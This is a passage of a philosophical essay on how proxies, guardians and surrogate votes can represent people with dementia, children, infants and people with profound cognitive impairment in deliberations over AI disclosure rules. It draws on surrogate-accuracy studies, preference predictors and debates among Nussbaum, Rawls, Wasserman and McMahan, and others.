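The philosopher Agnieszka Jaworska takes a position between them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she separates the ability to value something from the ability to act on that value in a complicated world. Someone with moderate Alzheimer's disease may still care deeply about her family even if she is too forgetful to arrange a visit from them. Jaworska thinks that such present values should guide decisions, with a proxy helping the person act on them.

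On a day when the woman is frightened and asks for her daughter, all three could agree that the companion should tell the daughter about the stranger who keeps calling about money. Even Dworkin gives authority to the earlier self only after a far more general loss of capacity than the inability to make complex decisions. The three would disagree later, if the woman no longer minded who read her conversations. Dworkin could still object to care staff reading them because she once valued her privacy, while Dresser would ask what harm the reading does her now.

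Bae sides with Dworkin but argues that Margo's directive contains a condition. If she refused treatment because she expected dementia to take away her self-awareness and her ability to plan (a reason that Dworkin's version does not include), her carers should check whether it has. Under the same approach, the woman's family would ask why she guarded her privacy. If she wanted to keep control of her money and her home, a stranger after her savings threatens that control, so telling her daughter respects her earlier values. If she guarded her privacy because she could not bear her family's pity, telling her daughter may not respect those values.

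A designer who simulates the woman takes a side in this dispute by choosing the data. A persona agent trained on her letters and emails would represent her earlier self, because she wrote nearly all of them before the dementia. One built from last month's conversations would represent her present self, and might give too much weight to one bad afternoon.

For decisions about her own companion, her present wishes should generally come first while she still has values of her own, and her earlier values should limit how much the companion reveals. In a deliberation about a general rule, her earlier self has no special claim to speak, because precedent autonomy gives her authority over her own life, not over other people's companions. A designer should model both selves and label each with its date. The earlier self can say what people fear losing to dementia, and the present self can say what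 it is like to be lost and frightened.

People in the early stages can avoid some of this conflict by planning ahead. The disability committee says that the person should choose when an advance directive starts and stops applying, and that neither should depend on a test of mental capacity. A companion could ask its user early on which events her daughter should hear about, and what to do if she later changes her mind.

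### How well relatives predict a patient's wishes

Substituted judgment works only if proxies can tell what the person would have wanted. *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2006) reviewed 16 studies of how well surrogates, the medical term for proxies, predict patients' choices. Patients said whether they would want a treatment in an imaginary situation, and surrogates separately predicted their answers. The studies covered 151 situations and collected 19,526 paired answers from 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates. In one situation, the patient had been in a coma for months after a stroke, and the choice was whether doctors should try to restart the patient's heart if it stopped.

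Surrogates predicted correctly 68% of the time. Surrogates whom the patient had chosen did no better than next of kin, and neither did those who had already discussed treatment with the patient. Several studies found that doctors were even less accurate.

How good 68% is depends on how much people's answers vary. If nearly everyone wants the same treatment, a surrogate can score well without knowing anything about the patient. Researchers correct for this with a statistic called kappa:

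κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the observed rate of agreement and *p*ₑ is the rate expected by chance, given how often each side says yes. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. In *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers: informed consent in hypothetical acute stroke scenarios*, 200 pairs of patients and surrogates considered whether the patient would want a clot-dissolving drug. They agreed 96% of the time. But 97.5% of each group said yes, so chance alone would produce agreement of about 95.1%, and kappa was 0.18. When the question was whether the patient would join a certain kind of clinical trial, kappa was −0.02. This helps explain why some writers say that surrogates barely beat chance while others report that they are right two-thirds of the time.

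A later review, *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia*, found similar accuracy. The median was 71%, half of the results fell between 64% and 75%, and the full range was 33% to 100%. The review also includes evidence that conversation can help. In a 1994 study of 50 pairs, prior discussion was associated with markedly better predictions, and in a 1997 study of 60 pairs, surrogates who had listened to the patient discuss values were more accurate than those who had not. These studies are too small to overturn the 2006 finding, but they make it too early to say that talking never helps.

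Some surrogates wrongly predict what a patient would choose because they are judging what would be good for the patient. *Prediction of life-story narrative for end-of-life surrogate's decision-making is inadequate* cites research in which 78% of surrogates focused more on the patient's well-being than on the patient's preferences. It also cites a review which found that relatives predicted better when researchers specifically told them to use substituted judgment. A guardian's instructions therefore matter, but they will not remove every error. *A mixed methods investigation of end-of-life surrogate decisions among older adults* found that people who believe in following their partner's wishes still cannot entirely put their own aside. Differences in how much risk each partner would accept may account for some of the mistakes.

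### How parents' reports compare with children's own

Researchers cannot run the same test with children too young to have settled wishes about treatment, but they can ask parents and children separately about the child's quality of life. Several studies use the Pediatric Quality of Life Inventory, a questionnaire about physical health, feelings, friendships and school. Many report an intraclass correlation, where 1 means parents and children gave the same scores and values near 0 mean almost no agreement.

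For 103 children aged five and a half to eight and a half, *Factors influencing agreement between child self-report and parent proxy-reports* gives a correlation of 0.09 between children's and parents' total scores, and 0.23 for the oldest group. Agreement was better among 105 pairs at an HIV clinic in Kathmandu, but it varied by topic. *Health-related quality of life in children with HIV/AIDS* reports 0.61 for physical functioning and 0.52 for emotional functioning, compared with 0.19 for social functioning and 0.17 for school. A parent can see whether a child is able to run more easily than what happens with other children at school, including the nine-year-old's bullying.

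Average scores can hide these disagreements. *An observational study of patient versus parental perceptions* found that average scores from children with chronic pain and from their parents mostly did not differ significantly. Yet only 30% of child-parent pairs had total scores within 4.5 points of each other on a 100-point scale.

Parents also err in different directions. Those in the study of 103 children rated their children's lives as better than the children did, as did parents of the younger pupils in *Elementary School-Aged Children's and Parents' Report of Health-Related Quality of Life*. Parents of seriously ill children tend to give lower ratings than their children do. *Health-Related Quality of Life in Children with Acute Leukaemia*, a review of childhood cancer research, says that parents report more impairment than their children do, possibly because of their own distress. Parents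 also gave lower scores in *HRQoL in Barth Syndrome*, on a rare genetic disease, although agreement was moderate to good. A designer therefore could not correct parents' answers by a fixed amount.

The cancer review recommends asking both parent and child where possible, since a disagreement may reveal an unmet need. It also says that children as young as five can report reliably on their own quality of life if the questions suit their age. This is a strong reason not to rely only on a parent for an account of a nine-year-old's experience.

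### Predicting wishes by computer

Because surrogates had a weak record, researchers asked whether statistics could do better. Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler (2007), in *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?*, tested a simple rule based on American opinion surveys. The rule predicts that a patient will want life-saving treatment if there is at least a 1% chance of recovering the ability to reason, remember and communicate, and will otherwise refuse it. It was right in 78.5% of cases, and surrogates were right in 78.4%. Both figures exceed 68%, probably because the researchers could use only the easier scenarios.

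On these questions, then, surrogates who knew the patient personally were no more accurate than a rule based on what most Americans want. But the rule is wrong about every patient who disagrees with the majority, and those patients most need a proxy who knows them. Critics also argue that treating people according to the preferences of their demographic group does not respect their autonomy, even when the prediction is right.

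Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024), in *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare*, propose a tool to meet this objection. They would further train a language model on material from one patient, such as emails, social media posts, past treatment decisions and answers to questionnaires. Doctors and relatives could then ask the model what the patient would want, how strongly, and how involved the patient would want the family to be. As evidence that this is feasible, they cite a model trained on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's writings that answered new questions much as he did, but imitating a philosopher's published arguments is much easier to check than predicting a private choice about dying. They had not built the predictor and knew of nobody who had tested one.

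The debate since then has mostly been about principle. *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* (2026) attacks the proposal, and *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (2026) defends it. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* (2026) says that research has yet to show how an AI system's predictions compare with those of surrogates. It also cites a review in which about 30% of patients changed their preferences unpredictably, which would limit any predictor, human or artificial. *Predicting patient reported outcome measures* reviews related models, which try to predict how patients would rate their own condition after treatment, and finds that their performance was poor to moderate. It adds that once a patient can no longer decide, nobody has a true answer to check a prediction against.

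Relatives who have made these decisions seem open to such help. *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors* reports interviews with 26 experienced surrogates. Of these, 21 supported using a predictor, though they wanted to control how doctors used it. The other five would not use one because they based their decisions on the patient's best interests.

Wilkinson, Savulescu and Earp (September 2026), in *Paediatric Preference Prediction*, consider a preference predictor for children. They begin with a case based on Hannah Jones, a British girl who refused a heart transplant, later accepted one, and said at 18 that she was glad she had changed her mind. A predictor might have foreseen this. But they argue that a child's predicted future wishes can only be evidence about the child's best interests and cannot serve as substituted judgment. An adult who writes an advance directive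 has a stake in what happens later, whereas a child's future self does not yet exist and has no authority over the child.

They also warn that a decision may change the wishes it is supposed to follow. Hannah may have come to accept surgery partly because her doctors let her refuse it. If a chatbot goes against the nine-year-old's wishes and tells a teacher about the bullying, the child may value secrecy more at 18 than if the chatbot had waited and encouraged the child to speak.

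For young people who will never have the capacity to decide, Wilkinson and colleagues think predicting what they would value is probably inappropriate. These young people will never become autonomous and able to confirm the prediction, and people without the impairment are a poor guide to what someone with it would value. Wilkinson and colleagues would keep best interests as the standard and give weight to whatever the person prefers now.

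### From treatment decisions to public rules

These findings give a designer reason to doubt that love and long acquaintance make someone an accurate proxy, but they do not provide an error rate for questions about AI values. More than 90% of the scenarios in the 2006 review involved treatment needed to save or prolong life, and all of them concerned what a patient wanted for themselves. A disclosure rule, by contrast, applies to everyone who uses the system. Relatives might predict a person's opinion of such a rule better than they predict the person's choices about treatment in a coma, because they have seen how the person handles secrets. They might also do worse, because people hide things from their relatives.

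The direction of proxies' mistakes matters as much as their number. Suppose 30% of a large group of people with dementia would want their companions to report to relatives, and that relatives who answer for them are right 68% of the time. If relatives are equally likely to be wrong about supporters and opponents, 0.3 × 0.68 + 0.7 × 0.32, or about 43%, of their answers will favour reporting. That overstates support but still leaves it below half. If every mistake consists of wrongly thinking that someone favours reporting, the figure is 30% + 32% = 62%, a majority. Relatives have a reason to err in this direction because they would receive the reports.

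Researchers could measure this by repeating the medical studies with a different question. They would ask people in the early stages of dementia what a companion should be allowed to tell their families, ask relatives separately to predict the answers, and publish the direction of the errors as well as the overall accuracy. They could do the same with nine-year-olds and their parents. The test cannot include the infant or the man, but researchers could check their guardians' claims about best interests in another way, such as by measuring whether infants whose monitors alert a nurse receive help sooner.

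## Whether a guardian's vote counts as the person's own

Suppose the guardian of the man with profound cognitive impairment judges his interests perfectly and votes to let only two senior staff see the record of his distress. The vote protects him, but that doesn't settle whether it counts as his own. A developer may claim that people like him helped choose the resulting rule only if the vote is his; otherwise, other people chose the rule with him in mind.

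### Nussbaum's argument from equal respect

Nussbaum (2009), in *The capabilities of people with cognitive disabilities*, defends votes cast by guardians. She holds that citizens with cognitive disabilities are the equals of other citizens, and that equal respect requires giving them an equal right to vote and serve on juries. Some cannot exercise these rights even with help, and if nobody acts for them, they lose the central functions of citizenship and their interests go uncounted. She therefore wants the guardian of someone who cannot form a view about candidates to be "empowered to exercise the function on that person's behalf and in her interests", as guardians already do with property and contracts.

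She also points out that a mother who votes with her disabled daughter in mind still has only one vote, although two people have an interest in the result.

Nussbaum anticipates the objection that guardians may vote badly. She replies that many citizens defer to others or know nothing about the candidates, and nobody takes away their votes. Khorasanee and Carter think she confuses poor judgment with a lack of regard for the person represented, because a citizen who votes foolishly still decides for herself. They also point out that guardians told to vote in someone's interests could still vote very differently. One might support a party that promises money for disabled people, another a party whose tax cuts might help the whole economy, and a third might reject the first party because it manages money badly. A guardian could also use both votes for their own interests.

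In Nussbaum's view, the right to vote is valuable both because it lets citizens press their interests and because it expresses their equal status. A conscientious guardian can press the person's interests, but it is much less clear that the guardian's vote gives that person the status of a voter.

### Children as a test of consistency

Wasserman and McMahan, in *Cognitive Surrogacy, Assisted Participation, and Moral Status*, accept that many people with cognitive impairments can vote with help. Their objections concern people who lack self-consciousness and cannot reason about what to do, and the man may be one of them.

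Wasserman and McMahan argue that Nussbaum cannot apply her position consistently. If having interests at stake were enough to justify a surrogate vote, wolves would need someone to vote against politicians who support shooting them from helicopters. Nussbaum appeals to human dignity, which wolves presumably lack, but they call the term a placeholder until somebody explains what dignity is and why it matters. Infants and children are a harder case for her because almost everybody recognizes their full moral status, yet no society gives them surrogates at the polls or on juries. A 12-year-old seems to have a better claim to take part than an adult with the most severe impairment, since the child is more capable and may have more interests at stake.

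One argument against giving children surrogate voters is that their parents already vote with them in mind, but then a disabled adult whose parents are alive would not need a surrogate either. Another is that children will vote when they grow up. Wasserman and McMahan reply that a promise of future rights does not satisfy a present right, just as 30-year-olds would not have equal citizenship if they had to wait until 50 to vote. They conclude that full moral status does not entail a right to vote.

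This objection succeeds only if it is acceptable to leave children without surrogates. Wasserman and McMahan admit that common practice does not prove it acceptable, since many societies have wrongly denied political rights to women and minorities. The charge of inconsistency does not apply to anyone who would give surrogates to both children and disabled adults, as the American law professors Kleinfeld and Sachs (2025) propose in *Give Parents the Vote*. They want parents to cast votes on behalf of their children, and court-appointed guardians to do the same for adults whom the law bars from voting because of mental incapacity.

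### Whose judgment a vote expresses

Wasserman and McMahan's other objection applies even if children and disabled adults are treated alike. They argue that surrogate voting is incoherent as a way of exercising the person's own right to vote. A vote expresses a decision based on a judgment, and the person has made no judgment about the candidates. A guardian can protect the person's interests but cannot carry out a decision the person never made.

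The difficulty is clearest with juries. Jurors swear to set their own interests aside, so the guardian cannot be there to press the man's interests. Nor can the guardian convey the man's general attitude towards evidence, because he has none. If he disliked loud voices and the guardian distrusted loud witnesses for that reason, the guardian would only be introducing a bias. Nussbaum concedes that the guardian would use their own judgment and that there would be no point in bringing the disabled person into the jury room. She cares that the person's name is in the pool, because this gives them an equal chance to perform the civic function. Wasserman and McMahan answer that the person has an equal chance of being summoned but no chance of performing the function. They also imagine a guardian who serves on the same jury both as themselves and on the person's behalf, and who votes to acquit in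 one role and convict in the other.

Kleinfeld and Sachs agree with them about juries, because a jury does not exist to represent each citizen's interests in proportion. They think elections are different, since one purpose of voting is to protect interests.

Wasserman and McMahan accept that voters may consider their own interests, but they point out that a voter is also free to ignore those interests and choose a charismatic candidate who will harm her. A guardian who did this on the man's behalf would be failing in their duty to him. They also reject Nussbaum's comparison with ignorant or docile voters, because they would exclude the man on the grounds that he cannot vote at all, even badly.

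The comparison with contracts is Nussbaum's best reply. When a guardian signs a lease for the man, the tenancy is his, although he never agreed to it. But a lease gives him something that can belong to him whoever signs it, such as a right to stay in the flat, while a vote leaves him with nothing comparable once it is counted. A vote is a particular person's because that person chose it, or at least chose who would cast it.

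Simulated deliberation makes this problem worse, because participants are supposed to change their minds. Suppose the guardian first opposes any record of the man's distress, then hears about a case of abuse in another home and decides to support a limited record. The guardian had a good reason to change sides, but the man has not reconsidered anything. A transcript that listed him among the participants who changed their minds would be false.

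### Trustees who replace the voter

Brighouse and Fleurbaey, in *Democracy and Proportionality*, see the guardian's role differently. They think power over a decision should be proportional to people's stakes, meaning how much the options affect their interests. Feeling strongly about a decision is not enough to give someone a stake in it. This rests on a more basic principle that everyone's interests should be effectively represented in proportion to their stakes. People should represent themselves where they can, and trustees should exercise the share of power that belongs to those who cannot.

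Brighouse and Fleurbaey describe having a trustee vote for someone with the most serious cognitive disabilities as excluding that person from the right to vote. They accept that this may carry some stigma, but justify it by arguing that these people's interests would be badly represented if they had to vote themselves. They would give a partially competent person a share of the vote proportional to their competence, and a trustee the rest. For example, if a nine-year-old's competence on the disclosure rule counted as 60% of the standard, the child would control 0.6 of a vote and a trustee 0.4. They would apply such discounts only where there is a publicly defensible measure of competence, such as age, and would treat everyone above a threshold equally.

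Weighting votes by stakes can protect a small group with much to lose from being outvoted by a large group with little to lose. Suppose nine care workers each have a stake of 1 in sharing the man's record with all staff, because it would save them time, and he has a stake of 10 in limiting access. If his trustee votes to limit access, he wins by 10 to 9. Brighouse and Fleurbaey prove that weighted majority voting can rank options by how well they serve everyone's interests, with extra concern for the worst off. But the proof assumes that everyone votes according to their interests. If the trustee wrongly thinks that sharing is good for the man, his larger stake gives the mistaken vote more weight, and the result is 19 to 0 against him.

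Wasserman and McMahan prefer this account because it does not present the trustee's power as the man's own vote. Kleinfeld and Sachs respond to the worry about stigma by saying that any insult comes from existing law, which already bars such people from voting. This is a fair defence of adding guardians' votes to an election, but it is less helpful for a simulated deliberation, where no existing law decides who may take part and the designer is responsible for any exclusion.

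Wasserman and McMahan are right that the vote cast for the man is the guardian's, because he neither made the decision nor chose the person who made it. But protecting his interests is a sufficient reason to give the guardian a vote.

### Assisted thinking

The philosophers Anita Silvers and Leslie Francis offer a way to reject that conclusion. They argue that, just as people use notebooks, reminders and one another to help them think, a person can use a trustee as a mental prosthesis. The trustee does part or all of the person's thinking, as an artificial leg does the work of a missing one. The aim is to work out the person's own idea of the good. They consider that idea authentic only if the person is its "sole inspiration" and every part of it fits that person.

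Wasserman and McMahan made their comparison with a tailor and a suit in response to this proposal. They also compared thinking on someone's behalf to moving her arm in a way she enjoys, which does not help her to move it unless she directs, authorizes or contributes to the movement. In the same way, a trustee's thinking is the person's own only if the person guides it or endorses the result.

A careful trustee could learn a lot about what is good for the man by watching him. He tenses when a certain care worker enters and calms down sooner when fewer people are around him. After months of such observations, the trustee might conclude that a good life for him includes quiet rooms and care from people he knows. Every part of this description would be based on his own reactions, so it would probably meet Silvers and Francis's standard. It would also be valuable because it would keep the trustee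 from relying instead on a general picture of what disabled people need.

But to vote on the disclosure rule, the trustee also has to decide whether a man who likes quiet is better off if the night staff can read about his bad days. Disclosure might bring more people into his room or keep them away. The man cannot accept or correct the trustee's reasoning. An artificial leg goes where its wearer wants to go, but here only the trustee chooses the direction. So although the observations make the vote better informed, they don't make it the man's own.

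The woman with dementia is different because she can still endorse a proposal on a good day, and she once had firm opinions. Wasserman and McMahan allow that a surrogate may carry out a person's own will if the person left instructions or said what she valued. If she told her daughter to vote for strict privacy whenever the issue came up, her daughter would be casting something close to her mother's vote. The nine-year-old can instruct a representative directly, then check whether the representative obeyed.

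### Dependent agency

In *Animals and the Frontiers of Citizenship* (2014), Will Kymlicka and Sue Donaldson base citizenship on membership in a society instead of the ability to reason. They mainly defend citizenship for domesticated animals, but they base part of their case on children and people with severe cognitive disabilities. They argue that the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child and the Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities already treat both groups as members who help shape social rules. If citizenship required people to reflect on principles and defend them, it would exclude many human beings, and everyone else would hold it for only part of their lives.

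On this view, people can express preferences through gestures, sounds and behaviour, and act as citizens through others who know how to interpret those preferences and act on them. Francis and Silvers earlier called this "dependent agency", because the person acts with the support of others. Kymlicka and Donaldson want interpreters to offer real alternatives and watch how the individual responds, instead of fixing the purpose of the relationship in advance and then asking how to make it less stressful.

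Kymlicka and Donaldson's main example of how interpretation can go wrong is the case of Bill and Lou, two oxen who had ploughed the fields of Green Mountain College in Vermont for ten years. After Lou injured his leg, Bill refused to work with another ox, and the college decided to slaughter both for hamburgers. A sanctuary offered to take them for free. The college refused, partly because it said moving would distress the oxen so much that they would be better off dead. Kymlicka and Donaldson think the college interpreted the oxen's interests in a way that suited itself. A care home that reads a resident's silence as consent to full reporting could make the same mistake, especially if full reports protect it from complaints.

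For the man, the method has advantages over guesswork. His carers could give the shift to a different worker and see whether he relaxes. They could also compare how quickly he settles in weeks when only two people receive alerts about his distress and in weeks when the whole team does. His reactions to the rule's consequences would then affect the rule in his own home. Even a good interpreter could not work out from those reactions what he would want for every home that uses the aid, because the man has experienced only his own.

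Dependent agency therefore gives him a larger role than Wasserman and McMahan's argument might suggest, but that role is in daily arrangements and in the evidence that other people consider. Kymlicka and Donaldson count domesticated animals as citizens while acknowledging that they cannot vote or take part in rational debate. Their argument does not require showing that he has voted, because a person can be a full member of a society and influence its rules without having a ballot cast in their name.

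### Votes for children, cast by parents

The case for parents' votes depends more on numbers than on status. *How to give children the vote* (Corak, 2012) proposes that children should have the right to vote from birth and that custodial parents should vote for them until the children grow up. Many writers call this Demeny voting after the demographer Paul Demeny, who mentioned the idea in 1986 on the last page of an article about low fertility.

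Kleinfeld and Sachs give the fullest argument for letting parents vote on their children's behalf. Children are about 23% of American citizens and have their own interests, for example in schools. They can't vote because they lack competence, but that is a reason for someone else to cast their votes, not a reason to ignore their interests. Parents already decide where children live, which school they attend and what medical treatment they receive. Children also already count when states draw electoral districts, which gives more power to the adults who live near them, so Kleinfeld and Sachs argue that strangers in effect already vote for children.

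Under their scheme, a single parent with one child would cast two votes, and two parents with one child would cast one and a half each. They deny that this is unfair to people without children. Currently, a household of two parents, three children and a grandparent who cannot vote has the same voting power as a childless couple, although it has three times as many people.

Three assumptions in this argument matter for a deliberation about AI values.

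Kleinfeld and Sachs treat voting as a way of giving interests proportional weight. They set aside theories that put public discussion ahead of majority voting, and acknowledge that on some of them, parents might do enough by stating their children's interests in the debate. In a simulated deliberation, one clear statement that a monitor might expose neglect could be as useful as 50 votes if the other participants take it seriously. The case for extra votes applies when the deliberation ends in a vote, because a group can win the argument and still be outvoted.

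The argument also assumes that parents have the right to define their children's interests. Kleinfeld and Sachs say a parent votes on a child's behalf even when the child would have voted differently, though they would let a parent request a separate ballot to vote as the child wishes. Their reasoning works better for school funding than for a rule on what an AI system tells parents. That rule would decide how far parents' authority over information extends, so it is circular to let parents settle it because they have that authority.

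Finally, it assumes that a badly used vote is no worse for the child than no vote. Barta (2024), in *A Case for Thinking of the Children*, imagines Adam, Eve, their young son Seth and a selfish stranger, Narcissus, on an island. Barta argues that if Eve casts Seth's vote, he is no less represented than when only the adults vote, even if she uses it entirely for herself. That is true, but Seth can still end up worse off. Suppose Eve wants Seth's monitor to report only to his parents, because it records how long she leaves him crying, while Adam and Narcissus want a nurse to know. Eve would lose two to one if only the adults voted, but casting Seth's vote as well gets her a tie.

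Barta's more general defence is that parents look after their children's interests better than the average voter does. This may be right across most political questions, but it does not show that parents are good proxies when their interests conflict with their children's. Brighouse and Fleurbaey argue that parents are well placed to recognize a child's short-term interests but have no special insight into children's long-term political interests. Their proposal would spread children's share of power across the whole electorate. This avoids giving parents extra power, but it leaves strangers holding the children's votes, which Kleinfeld and Sachs criticize.

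### What the extra votes do to a result

Suppose that 100 adults vote on a rule that AI systems report what they learn about a child only to the child's parents. Forty of the adults are parents, with 50 children between them. Seventy percent of the parents and 40% of the non-parents support the rule. The table shows the result when the parents also vote on their children's behalf, in the same proportions as they vote for themselves.

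| Votes | Number | In favour |
|---|---|---|
| Parents, for themselves | 40 | 28 |
| Non-parents | 60 | 24 |
| **Adults only** | **100** | **52 (52%)** |
| Parents, for their children | 50 | 35 |
| **Adults and children** | **150** | **87 (58%)** |

Support rises by six percentage points, although nobody has changed their mind or consulted a child. The parents now control 90 of the 150 votes, enough to decide the matter by themselves if they all agree. The extra votes only repeat the parents' own views, so the larger majority is not evidence that children want the rule.

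In a population with a different makeup, the votes parents cast for their children can turn a defeat into a win. By Kleinfeld and Sachs's figures, the American population is roughly 23% children, 19% parents who live with them and 58% everyone else. If American parents and non-parents held the same opinions as the adults in the example, the rule would lose with 47% of the vote when only adults were counted, but win with 53% when parents also voted for their children.

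The children's own votes could have the opposite effect. If all 50 were old enough to answer and only 15 favoured the rule, adding their votes to the adults' would give 67 of 150 in favour, or 45%. Kleinfeld and Sachs could reply that young children often misjudge their own interests, so 45% is not necessarily the better result. That is a reason to debate how much weight the children's answers deserve, but the 58% figure still doesn't measure what children think.

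Whether the extra votes change the result also depends on how votes are counted. The group-aware consensus formula from Anthropic's public-input exercise multiplies the rates of agreement in different opinion groups. If the groups were parents and non-parents, the score would be 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.28 both before and after the parents received their extra votes, because the parents' rate of agreement would still be 70%. A designer could therefore give children 50 votes without changing the result.

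### Reserved seats and independent guardians

One remedy is to reserve seats for people whose interests the other participants might neglect. The organizers would set the number of seats in advance, and parents would not control them. If the organizers added 50 reserved seats to the 100 adults in the example, the rule would start with 52 votes and need 76 of 150 for a majority, so at least 24 people in the reserved seats would have to support it. Real nine-year-olds could fill some of these seats, but adults would have to fill those for infants and for people like the man.

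Barta suggests that such adults could be delegates, chosen and trained to represent children faithfully. Kleinfeld and Sachs object to appointing an outsider, because they want somebody who already has general responsibility for the child and authority to decide what the child's interests are. But Brighouse and Fleurbaey point out that the same trustee need not represent a person on every subject. A parent could vote on what a chatbot may teach a child about religion, and an independent guardian could vote on what it may report to parents. This would use the parent's knowledge on the first question while avoiding their conflict of interest on the second.

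The man may also need an independent guardian if he has no personal one. Kleinfeld and Sachs would not let a care home, or a social worker acting professionally, cast a resident's vote. This sensibly stops a home from collecting its residents' votes, but it would leave the man with nobody to vote on his behalf. An independent guardian could do so after hearing from the carers who know his reactions. Khorasanee and Carter's safeguards for voting aides would suit this role too, including spot checks by another aide who also spends time with the person.

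Reserved seats can give too much power to whoever fills them. If a single organization controlled all 50 votes, it could pass the rule with the support of only 26 of the 100 adults. The delegates should therefore judge separately and come from more than one organization. Creating 50 persona agents would not achieve this, because agents running on the same model tend to agree and could vote as a bloc.

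It is also hard to make delegates answer to the people they represent. In *The Child as Democratic Citizen*, Rehfeld counts the power to hold a representative to account, even one acting on the citizen's behalf, as an element of democratic citizenship. The nine-year-old can do some of this by asking a delegate to explain a vote and complaining if the explanation is poor, but the infant and the man cannot. Someone else would need the power to remove their delegate. The developer should not have that power, because it could replace any delegate who voted against a profitable product. A panel drawn from disabled people's organizations and child-protection bodies would be a better choice, if it could see the delegates' reasons as well as their votes.

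The published results should list each of these votes under the name of the delegate who cast it, with the person or group whose interests the delegate was there to protect. Without the delegate's name, readers could mistake it for the vote of that person or group.

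## Interests weighed by others

When the other participants weigh the infant's interests, nobody has to invent the infant's opinions or claim that a guardian's vote is the infant's own. But the infant has no seat, so it depends on how much the participants care and how well they understand what a rule would do.

### Rawls's contract and the people outside it

Philosophers have examined a similar arrangement in John Rawls's theory of justice. Rawls held that principles are just if free and equal people would agree to them under fair conditions. He imagined the parties choosing behind a "veil of ignorance", which hides their race, sex, class and talents. Each party seeks their own advantage, but since any of them might turn out to be rich or poor, each has a reason to protect both groups.

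Rawls lets the parties know that their abilities fall within the normal range. Hiding this from them would be the obvious way to protect the man with profound cognitive impairment, since any of them might then be in his position. In *Beyond the Social Contract*, a set of lectures from 2002 and 2003, Nussbaum quotes Rawls's assumption that all citizens are "fully cooperating members of society over a complete life". Rawls leaves provision for people with severe impairments to a later stage, when legislators know how common the impairments are and what care costs.

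The philosopher Cynthia Stark (2007), in *How to Include the Severely Disabled in a Contractarian Theory of Justice*, quotes Rawls as finding it obvious that we have duties to every human being, however severely impaired. He did not say whether these are duties of justice. Stark also explains that his assumption of cooperation covers a complete life, so it includes ordinary children, who will cooperate later. The theory therefore covers the infant and the nine-year-old but not the man. The woman with dementia is harder to place, because she cooperated for decades but will not recover.

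Nussbaum thinks Rawls had reasons for leaving the man out and could not easily have included him. Rawls ranked people as better or worse off by income and wealth, which would no longer work if physical and mental abilities counted too. The parties to his social contract also cooperate for mutual advantage, and they would lose economically by including people whose care costs more than their work produces. Nussbaum's example is Sesha, Eva Kittay's daughter, who loves music and hugs her parents but will never walk, talk or read. Economic return could not justify the care she needs.

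Rawls hoped to extend his theory of justice to people with limited deliberative capacity later. Nussbaum replies that the delay affects the principles themselves. The parties in Rawls's theory draw up a list of the basic goods that a society should distribute, and the list omits care, although everyone needs care at some point.

A developer could make the same mistake by settling a general rule first and asking about care homes afterwards. Suppose participants decide that an AI system may report only to the person who uses it. That rule is reasonable for adults who type their own questions, but it makes no sense for the man, whose aid exists to inform other people. Any exception for him would have to fit a rule written without considering him.

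### Trustees for people who cannot take part

Nussbaum traces the problem to confusing the question of who makes the principles with the question of whom they are for. In a contract for mutual advantage, the parties make principles for one another, so the two groups are the same. She credits utilitarians with keeping the questions separate, since they seek justice for every being that can feel, including many that could never help make the principles.

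Her distinction supports the third arrangement in one respect. The man can be one of the people the participants are choosing a rule for even if he does not take part in the deliberation.

The philosopher T. M. Scanlon, who bases right and wrong on principles that nobody could reasonably reject, suggested two ways to account for people who cannot reason about principles. The people making the agreement could also act as trustees for them, or the agreement could cover only part of morality. Nussbaum considers whether his suggestion could repair Rawls's theory, though she notes that Scanlon was not choosing political principles and did not propose it for that purpose.

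She concludes that trustees would not solve Rawls's problem. The man would matter only because one of the parties happened to care about him, not as an end in himself. *Disability and the Social Contract*, Silvers and Stein's review of Nussbaum's later book, describes how this could affect the result. Productive people might provide generously for disabled relatives, because worrying about them would interfere with work, but they would design that support from their own point of view. A deliberation among relatives could similarly produce a disclosure rule that mainly reassures relatives.

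Nussbaum's objection is right about trustees who act only from affection, but a trustee can also act from duty. A court may appoint a trustee for an orphan whom nobody loves, and the trustee must protect the orphan because the orphan has a claim to protection. A designer could likewise tell participants that they owe the man consideration whether or not they feel anything for him.

This answers the complaint about his status better than the complaint about results. If a participant ignores the instruction, the man cannot object, and the other participants may not notice. Nussbaum's later proposal, that guardians should vote for people who cannot, at least gives one identifiable person the duty. When everyone shares the duty, each participant may assume somebody else has thought about him.

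### Stark's defence of the contract

Nussbaum's alternative, the capabilities approach, starts from what people need to live with dignity. *Respecting Human Dignity* (Stark, 2009) describes a list of ten capabilities, including living a life of normal length, moving about freely and forming attachments to others. Governments must bring each citizen up to a minimum level of every capability, and plenty of one cannot make up for a lack of another. The man is entitled to all this whether or not anyone else gains from it.

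Stark thinks Nussbaum, by giving up the contract, loses a way to justify principles to the people who must obey them. Both philosophers accept that the ability to act for reasons is one source of human dignity. Stark argues that people who have this ability are owed a justification for any principle the state forces them to obey. A contract provides this justification by showing what they would have reason to accept. Nussbaum draws her list from intuitions about dignity and checks it against people's informed wishes, but Stark thinks this does not show that everyone subject to the list has reason to accept it.

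Nussbaum answers that people with very different religions and philosophies could all endorse the list, in what Rawls called an overlapping consensus. Stark replies that this consensus is also an agreement among people who can reason. The man cannot join it, so others would have to accept the list on his behalf, acting as the trustees Nussbaum rejected.

Stark's reply succeeds against the objection to trustees, because under either theory only people who can reason justify principles to one another. But it does not show that a contract would treat the man well. *Disability and Contractual Expectations*, which summarizes a book on severe intellectual disability, argues that even recent attempts to include such people in contract theories either fail to give them a robust moral status or make their status derivative or contingent.

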